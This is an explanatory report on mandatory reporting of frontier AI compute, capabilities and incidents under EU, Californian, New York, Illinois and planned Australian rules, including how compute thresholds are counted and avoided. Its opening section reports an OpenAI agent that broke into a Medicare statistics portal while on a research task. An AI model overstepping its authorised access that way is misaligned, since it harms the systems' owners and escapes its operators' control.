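# Mandatory reporting of AI compute and capabilities, and how companies respond to it

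## What AI companies must report, and to whom

Mandatory AI reporting requires the developers of the most capable AI models, and sometimes the owners of the hardware, to give a government facts about their work. These are mainly how much computing power a company holds or uses, what its models can do, how it uses those models in-house, and what has gone wrong. A pure reporting rule forbids nothing, but most of the laws described below add some further duty, such as keeping to a published safety plan. As of December 2026, the European Union and California have such rules in force. New York and Illinois start theirs on 1 January 2027, and Australia has announced that it will legislate.

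### Why governments ask

The case for mandatory reporting is that AI companies know more about their systems than regulators do. A company knows how many chips it has running, how its unreleased model behaved in last week's tests and which safeguards failed, while a regulator knows only what the company has published and what journalists, researchers and former employees have revealed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the dilemma this creates for policymakers, who may entrench a bad rule if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. Reporting requirements are meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence while companies, which have much of the expertise, keep designing their own precautions.

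An incident in Australia illustrates the gap. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that works through a task by itself) was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed the responsible agency at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message a day and a half later, and the Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI itself may not have known about the breach for some of those 83 days, and a duty to report can only make a company share information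 it already has.

In the findings that open California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), generally called SB 53, lawmakers acknowledge that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. They justify mandatory reporting by saying that not every developer reports consistently or fully enough. The New York legislature adopted nearly the same sentence. Neither act offers figures to support this claim, so it is best read as the lawmakers' judgement. Even if companies are honest, officials cannot directly compare their reports when each developer chooses its own tests and dates.

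### Compute, models and the parties to a report

Compute means the computing power used to train or run AI models, or the hardware that supplies it. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, using large amounts of data. Running the model means using the trained weights to answer a question or do a task. Regulators count training compute as a total, in FLOP, and hardware speed as a rate, in FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse. Under SB 53, the duties begin with models trained using more than 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, while 100,000 such chips running at full speed would take under twelve days.

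California law defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, such as the models behind well-known chatbots. The reporting entity is the company or person the law requires to report, and the reporting authority is the public body that receives the reports. In California and New York, the reporting entity is a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model above the compute line. Only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the heavier duties.

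In these two states, compute determines who must report, but the reports themselves need to say little about it. In California, a developer's public report on a new model must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. The act does not require a FLOP count or a number of chips.

### The path of a report

Between the fact and the official who acts on it there are six steps.

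1. The legislature or an agency defines whom the rule covers. If the definition falls behind the technology, dangerous models stay outside and no later step brings them back in. The California Legislature allowed for this: from 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, and must consider whether outsiders could verify who falls under them.
2. The company measures. It counts training operations, runs tests and logs failures. Much can go wrong here innocently, through missing records, weak tests or, as in the Medicare case, a log that nobody reads for weeks.
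3. The company decides whether the duty applies. It usually makes this decision alone, and the wording often leaves room. One kind of reportable incident in California turns on whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", a question on which two honest engineers could differ. A company may also arrange or count its activity so that it falls just below the line.
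4. The company files. It may leave things out, or bury them in a long document. The law itself also thins the data: large developers in California send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, and they may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, provided they describe and justify the cuts and keep the full version for five years.
5. The authority checks. California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, must review the incident reports that developers send. The act sets no matching duty to review the summaries on internal use.
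6. The authority acts. It may warn other agencies, demand changes, start a case or publish what it has learned. In California the disaster agency receives the reports but only the Attorney General can sue over them. The agency must also publish a yearly account of incidents, anonymised and aggregated, which may not be easy to make informative when so few companies fall under the law.

Most false or missing data will enter while the company is measuring, deciding what to report and filing, because nobody outside the company has seen the data yet. If checking is weak, those errors will remain. The way a report is used can also make later reports less accurate. If a company's candid report is quoted in a lawsuit, the company will probably write the next one less candidly.

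### How the present rules came about

The first American attempt at mandatory reporting was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report to the Department of Commerce on their training runs, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their safety tests. Holders of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Unlike the Californian and New York acts, the order directly required information about hardware. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the federal government came to oppose state regulation of frontier AI even as rules based on published safety frameworks were becoming more common.

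The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models (roughly, foundation models) began on 2 August 2025. Developers of the most capable of these, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must notify the European Commission once they know they are building one. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. According to its notice *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission's AI Office may now demand information, ask for access to a model to test it, require a developer to reduce a risk, impose fines and have a model withdrawn. The notice presents "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies as the first tool, so the office is holding most of its new powers in reserve. Many developers were already cooperating. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually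 Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the voluntary Code of Practice that has guided compliance.

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. Under the law, companies publish their safety frameworks and reports on new models on their own websites. They send incident reports and summaries on their internal use of models to the state in confidence, and these documents are exempt from California's public records law.

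New York Governor Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 while objecting that it was too broad and too vague, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The required frameworks and transparency reports are now nearly identical in the two states, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical. But the amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail", a phrase California's act lacks. California also lets developers set their own reasonable schedule for the summaries on internal use, while New York developers need the office's agreement.

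The larger difference is that New York bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Each developer must name its owners and contact persons in the statement and renew it at least every two years. It must also pay a share of the costs of the state's Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) office. The Paypers reported the opening of the office's registration portal, which companies must use by 1 January 2027. A new evaluation centre at Binghamton University will give DIGIT some technical capacity to review the frameworks that companies submit, though the centre has no track record yet.

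Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the start of the framework and audit duties at 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act. The firm argues that the three states have together set a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their frontier models in those states as well as everywhere else. This seems fair for the content of the reports, but the deadlines and the receiving offices still differ. In Illinois, incident reports go to two bodies at once, as Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains.

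| Jurisdiction | Law | Reporting authority | Kinds of report | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Executive Order 14110 | Department of Commerce | Training runs, protection of weights, safety-test results; location and power of large clusters | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| European Union | AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | Notice of a model with systemic risk; technical documentation; serious incidents | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
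| California | SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Public: safety framework, report on each new model. Confidential: risks from internal use, incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, plus a disclosure statement on owners and contacts | Starts 1 January 2027; registration open |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General for incidents as well | As in California, plus results of yearly independent audits | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
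| Australia | AI Standards (planned) | New regulator, with the AI Safety Institute | Incidents; published safety frameworks; independent evaluations | Announced 10 November 2026; no draft law |

### Washington: promises and bills

The United States has only voluntary federal arrangements for frontier developers. The order President Trump signed in June 2026 invites companies to submit new models for government testing and expressly states that it should not be read as a licensing requirement, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with the president that is also voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord has since gained deadlines, which no statute requires companies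 to meet. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and a review by a committee of each company's board by 31 January 2027.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would change this, none of which is law. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with sponsors from both parties. Representative Lori Trahan now has a revised version without Obernolte's name on it. It is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam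 Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent organisations for the testing.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, so companies would no longer do all the measuring themselves. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities, or the inputs to its models, may grow. A limit on inputs would be hard to enforce without regular figures on compute, so the draft may bring back the kind of hardware reporting that ended with Executive Order 14110. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain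 under divided government.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments also face the problem that the companies whose reports they would want are based abroad. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the legal texts of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. It sorts each provision into one of four categories: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain conduct, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three categories, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU had a binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models. Most reporting duties ran through channels built for other purposes and applied to those who use AI in their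 services, such as platforms and supervised firms. An incident inside a developer's own laboratory could easily fall outside these channels.

The United Kingdom has a well-regarded public testing body, the AI Security Institute, but imposes no general reporting duty on developers. *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting and statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British law.

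Australia intends to go further by imposing binding duties on every frontier AI company that operates in the country. The government announced the plan on 10 November 2026, the day it released the recommendations of its review of the Medicare breach. Under the six proposals described in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, notify the government rapidly of incidents, publish safety frameworks and adapt as standards change. If parliament enacts the evaluation duty, Australia will join the EU, the only place where Schwab and colleagues found one. The bill is expected in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

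A parliamentary committee has since recommended that evaluators have "employee-like access" to a laboratory, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), which summarises the committee's final report. The committee also recommended a use limitation, which is a legal limit on what the state may do with reported information. Regulators could not base penalties on what a company was obliged to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, though they could still investigate independently. The government has agreed to explore protections of this kind but has not committed to any. It also has not decided which companies the law will cover. The test for a "frontier AI company" could depend on training compute, what a model can do, revenue or some other measure.

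## Who is covered: thresholds and how compute is counted

The laws in force mostly use training compute to decide whom they cover, because a company can estimate it before training starts. A large run needs thousands of chips, which the company has to book in advance, but nobody knows what the model can do until it is tested. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore ask providers (the EU's term for developers who put a model on the European market) to estimate total training compute before the main run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use in case the model exceeds it later.

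Compute is also convenient because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. Capability tests provide no equally simple measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that argues for an international means of pausing AI development, rejects evaluations as the main trigger because they cannot account for every risk. Relying on evaluations would also make coverage depend on how hard a company had looked for dangerous abilities. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but considers a compute threshold the most suitable approach for now.

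### The thresholds and the reasons for them

The first of the EU's two thresholds is 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Above it, the Commission ordinarily treats a model as general-purpose if it generates language, or makes images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters, a size that the AI Act's preamble associates with general ability. The Commission can also count a model below the threshold as general-purpose, or exclude one above it, such as a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech.

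The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and the duties for systemic risk begin at that point. The preamble treats total training compute as a relevant metric for identifying such models. Bertuzzi (2026) points out in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the figure dates from 2023, and the technology has advanced since then. Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an estimate by Austria's regulator cited in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. That is nearly four times the European threshold but well under the American one.

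California and New York set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure Executive Order 14110 had used for its reporting duty. In California, the threshold was part of a political settlement. The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes lawmakers then made to SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. They removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. These were concessions about who should carry the burden, so neither number is evidence of which models are dangerous. New York first defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on compute, then switched to California's revenue test in the amendments of March 2026.

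The revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of risk. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing could train the world's most capable model and still have to file only a basic report on each model and notices of serious incidents. In New York, even those duties are only weakly enforceable against such a company, because the act's main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

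### Estimating a training run

For large language models of the usual design, the Commission's guidelines give a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N should include only the active ones.

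Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about seven times the European threshold and 28 per cent below the American one. The developer then uses another 3 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. If this later training counts, the total is 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP and the model crosses the American threshold; otherwise it stays below.

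A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. If 20,000 of them run at half that speed for 84 days, they perform 7.2 × 10^25 operations, the same as in the first stage of the example. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the total falls to 5.7 × 10^25. The number of chips and the days they ran appear on invoices, so most honest disagreement would probably be about the share of peak speed achieved.

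The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes to be accurate within 30 per cent. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. A 30 per cent margin matters little for a model far above the threshold, but it can determine whether a borderline model is covered. Applied to the example's total of 1.02 × 10^26, it gives a range from about 7.1 × 10^25 to 1.33 × 10^26, which spans the American threshold. The California and New York statutes do not specify a method or a margin. New York's Department of Financial Services could still set them by regulation, because the amended act gives it what Davis Wright Tremaine calls broad rulemaking authority.

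### Which operations count

New York and California both define a frontier model by its total training compute, which explicitly includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The example model exceeds the compute threshold by two per cent and is therefore a frontier model in both states.

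The Commission's general rule, set out in its guidelines, is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data (training material written by an AI model), unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Providers may leave out compute used for safety tests, research whose only product is what the staff learned, and auxiliary models such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

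| Compute spent on | EU, under the Commission's guidelines | California and New York, under the statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts unless the data is public; discarded output included | Not mentioned |
| Earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Counts | Counts where the developer modifies an earlier foundation model; merging not mentioned |
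| Training the larger model in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and exploratory research | Does not count | Not mentioned |

The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the long first stage that builds its general abilities. It counts everything the same provider does to the model afterwards as part of the same model, so a model can cross the threshold after its release. This matters more as developers keep training models that are already on sale.

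Companies often modify models that others developed, and the EU sets a separate threshold for this. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the first stage of the example, a third would be 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than most companies will ever use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that if the original model has systemic risk, a company that passes the threshold takes on all the duties for such models, including notification. If the original is an ordinary model, the company only has to document its own changes.

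The American definitions appear to exempt most such companies as well. New York's covers a person who trains a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. On a natural reading, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model has not used the compute that went into the original training run. Both approaches leave out modifications that use little compute but have large effects. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they run, finds that fine-tuning can remove the controls built into a model, and this can take far less than a third of the original compute.

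### Staying below the line

How easily companies can stay just below a threshold depends on the rule's design, including how it classifies compute. The Commission's guidelines count compute used for training but exclude compute used for exploratory research. Companies decide which category applies, and the boundary is not always obvious when one team's experiment supplies another team's data.

A company that concludes it is below the threshold has no reason to send anyone its calculation. The EU partly addresses this by requiring providers of general-purpose models, even those well below 10^25 FLOP, to keep technical documentation that includes the computational resources they used, and to hand it over on request. Some open-source models are exempt. California and New York impose no similar duty on developers below their thresholds. The National Law Review advises companies to write a "coverage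 memorandum" that records their computing assumptions, affiliates' revenue and connections to New York. If the law required such a memorandum, regulators could use it to check a company's claim that it is exempt.

A developer might also try to stay under the thresholds by dividing the work among related companies. In both California and New York, the revenue test includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates. California's definition of an affiliate, reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers any person who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. The compute test does not mention affiliates. New York's definition of a "person" includes a group of persons acting in concert, which should cover two subsidiaries that split one training run, but no court has tested this yet. In the EU, work done on a provider's behalf is treated as part of the same model, and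 the compute used to produce any merged weights also counts, so splitting a run would achieve little.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, is harder to deal with. The smaller model acquires much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Suppose a company uses the example model to generate 10^13 tokens of private text and trains a model with 3 × 10^10 parameters on them. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, which comes to 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total of 9.8 × 10^24 is just under the European threshold, because the 10^26 operations used to train the larger model do not count. If the company had generated twice as much text and discarded half, the total would be 1.78 × 10^25, which exceeds the European threshold. Both totals are far below the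 American threshold.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered some distilled models. The version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model in two ways, according to a summary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' writing. One was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The other was a model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The March 2026 amendments replaced the whole article of the law with one that has no distillation clause.

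Hochul's objections to New York's original act were general. California's act has never had a distillation clause, so the aim of aligning the two acts is enough to explain why New York's clause was deleted. The deletion does not imply a judgement that distilled models are safe.

The effect depends on who distils the model. A company that distils its own frontier model is still a frontier developer and must maintain its framework and meet its other duties. It does not have to publish a report on the small model or report incidents that involve only that model, though California encourages developers to report incidents with foundation models below the threshold. If a different company trains a small model on answers it has collected from the larger one, neither that company nor its model is covered.

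### Does compute still predict capability?

Threshold avoidance matters more when training compute is a poor guide to danger, and it is arguably becoming a poorer one. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so any fixed threshold goes out of date, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers or giving it tools and memory. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses more compute when it runs. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

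Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning already count towards the thresholds in the EU and in both states, so a developer does not lower its total by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning. No threshold counts the compute a model uses to answer its users, which is a bigger problem. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that describes four ways to keep a powerful model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using a lot of compute when the model runs. The Commission's rules on reused weights partly address the first three, but counting training compute more carefully cannot address the fourth.

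Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. The laws rest on a weaker assumption, that compute identifies most of the models worth asking about, and Ansari would also keep thresholds as an initial screen. The harder objection is that a threshold can both cover less capable models and miss more capable ones. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, complains that 10^25 FLOP covers less capable models than the EU intended, and asks for 10^26. Raising the threshold would address that complaint but let more small, efficient models escape, so no single number can fix both problems.

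### Changing the number, or going around it

The simplest response is to revise the threshold. The companion survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. It also reports that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate, compute growth would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in roughly 20 months, which makes the periodic review the more valuable part of the proposal.

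There is little agreement on where to set the compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them specify thresholds above which training would be prohibited, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. One of the four adds a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. These are proposed bans, which call for more caution than a duty to report, but a reporting law could also set a separate limit for post-training.

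The power to revise thresholds differs by jurisdiction. The European Commission can change its threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. California's lawmakers considered letting the Attorney General adjust by regulation who falls under SB 53, but removed that power from the bill. The Department of Technology's yearly review can only recommend changes, which the legislature must pass a new law to adopt. This falls somewhat short of the advice from the expert group the governor had convened. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and urged policymakers to have mechanisms for replacing the metric as well as updating its value. It mentioned the number of users as another possible measure.

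The EU combines its compute threshold with a capability test. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP may argue, using actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model harmless, since the law requires the provider to maintain those safeguards. It also treats "most advanced" as a standard that changes over time, so a model that counted as advanced in 2024 may now have a good case for release from the heavier duties. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the Act as imposing those duties only on models that are highly capable and also pose a systemic risk, which the Act defines separately.

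The Commission can also designate models below the threshold one at a time, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Only one of the criteria for doing so concerns compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should use this power on ESM3, a model for designing proteins that took about 10^24 FLOP to train. A compute threshold can miss such models, because a specialised biological model may raise serious concerns at a tenth of the threshold. However, the duties begin only once the Commission has informed the provider, so the Commission must first find the model without a notification. Designation also takes expert staff, and LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described the Commission as under-resourced.

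### The European review and the number of companies covered

The Commission has been considering a new threshold for more than a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 it was preparing to brief member states on the plans. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, while experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported a revision together with a way for providers to rebut the presumption. An internal note from February 2026 listed the threshold review among the year's priorities but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If compute is becoming a worse guide to systemic risk, the criteria seem to deserve priority over the threshold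 review.

By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. The Omnibus, a July 2026 package, delayed other parts of the AI Act but left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. In September Ansari still listed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in force.

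The number of companies with models above the EU threshold is unclear. In late August 2026 the Commission sent requests for information (formal demands for answers or documents) to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was reviewing their replies on safety and security. The Commission did not name the companies, and a request does not mean that a company has broken the law or has a model above the threshold, so 30 is at best a rough indication. New York may soon have a firmer figure for a narrower group, because every large frontier developer operating there must register by 1 January 2027.

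## Registers of large computing clusters

A training threshold relies on the developer's own calculation of how much compute it used. A compute register, an official list of who holds large amounts of AI hardware, what kind it is and where it is, would let officials compare that figure with the hardware the developer holds. A developer's claim that training its latest model took well under 10^26 operations is easier to believe if the company holds 5,000 advanced chips than if it holds 200,000.

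The most detailed published design for such a register is a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to carry out Executive Order 14110. The rule did not take effect, but anyone who drafts another register will also have to decide who must report, what counts as a cluster and how often reports are due.

### The 2024 proposal, field by field

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys of defence industries, set out the rule in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about whether American industry can supply the armed forces, so it justified the rule mainly by defence needs. It wanted to know how many American companies were developing the most capable models or had the hardware to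 do so, and whether the models were safe and secure enough for military suppliers to use. In BIS's accompanying press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), an official called the rule a system for identifying new capabilities at the frontier of research.

The duty to report fell on any "covered U.S. person". This included citizens, permanent residents, individuals located in the country, and any organisation formed under American law, along with its foreign branches. Universities and research centres could count as well as businesses. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that all the new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, which is a small burden for anyone who can afford such a cluster.

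Covered persons had to notify BIS of training runs above 10^26 operations. They also had to report acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with both networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second.

These words describe events and do not clearly cover a company that only continues to own a cluster. The proposal's introduction mentions companies that "possess" clusters, so BIS probably meant to include them. Read literally, though, the rule would have let an owner report a cluster once, confirm for seven quarters that it had nothing new, and then stop filing while the cluster was still running. Officials would have had to work out from a record of purchases who still owned which clusters.

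Notices were due by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, and had to list relevant activities planned for the next six months. BIS would therefore have learned about most projects that needed new hardware before they began.

A company that already owned the hardware could have finished a training run before its answers to BIS were due. If a developer had decided in May to start a run in June and finish it in early August, its April notice would not have mentioned the run, and its next notice would have been due on 15 July. Even if BIS had sent questions that day, the answers would not have been due until 14 August, after the run had ended.

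The quarterly notice only alerted BIS, which would then send questions that the company had to answer within 30 days. The company had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. The questions had to cover training activities and their security, who held the model weights and how they protected them, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and other matters of safety or national security.

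That list did not include the location or size of a cluster, although the executive order had required both. BIS could have added them, because the list was a minimum, but the two most important entries in a hardware register would then have depended on a questionnaire that companies would have seen only after notifying BIS.

For seven quarters after a company notified BIS, it had to confirm each quarter in which it had no relevant activity. The provision was sensible because officials can later check a signed statement that nothing happened, but they can't tell what a missing email means. A company that had never crossed a threshold filed nothing, as under the state laws.

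BIS had already run a pilot, a mandatory survey issued on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, models covered by the executive order. Under the proposed rule, companies that had answered in full would have needed to report only changes. The pilot went to developers, so it may have gathered little about firms that own hardware and rent it out. The Defense Production Act forbids publication of the answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence, so outsiders cannot judge how complete they were.

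### How many chips make a reportable cluster

The number of chips implied by the speed test depends on how a company counts operations. Chips can store each number with fewer binary digits, or bits, which makes arithmetic faster but less precise. The H100 speed used in the previous section, about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, is for 16-bit arithmetic. The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

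Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, which the proposal counted as two operations. It excluded sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation and can double its advertised speed. It referred only to "integer or floating-point operations" and did not specify their precision in bits.

| Way of counting | H100 speed (operations per second) | H100s needed to reach 10^20 | Under the proposal |
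|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | about 101,000 | Possible reading |
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | about 50,500 | Possible reading |
| 16-bit, multiply-and-add as one operation | 4.95 × 10^14 | about 202,000 | Excluded |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | about 25,000 | Excluded |

A cluster of 70,000 H100s can perform 6.9 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which would have been below the reporting threshold. In 8-bit arithmetic it can perform 1.39 × 10^20, well above the threshold. The rule's phrase "theoretical maximum" supports using the 8-bit figure, because developers can use 8-bit arithmetic for much of a training run. But the rule measured performance "for AI training", so a company that trained only in 16-bit arithmetic could have argued in good faith for the lower figure. At most 15 companies were expected to file, so a few such disagreements would have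 changed the register substantially.

American export controls rate chips by "total processing performance", which multiplies speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,840 in both 16-bit arithmetic (990 × 16) and 8-bit arithmetic (1,980 × 8). A register that used this measure with a threshold of 1.6 × 10^9 would cover clusters of about 101,000 or more H100s, whichever of the two precisions their owners used.

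With newer chips, smaller clusters also cross a fixed threshold. By Rahman's figures, each of the 72 processors in Nvidia's later GB200 rack performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so around 44,000 of them reach 10^20. BIS said it would update the thresholds as the technology advanced.

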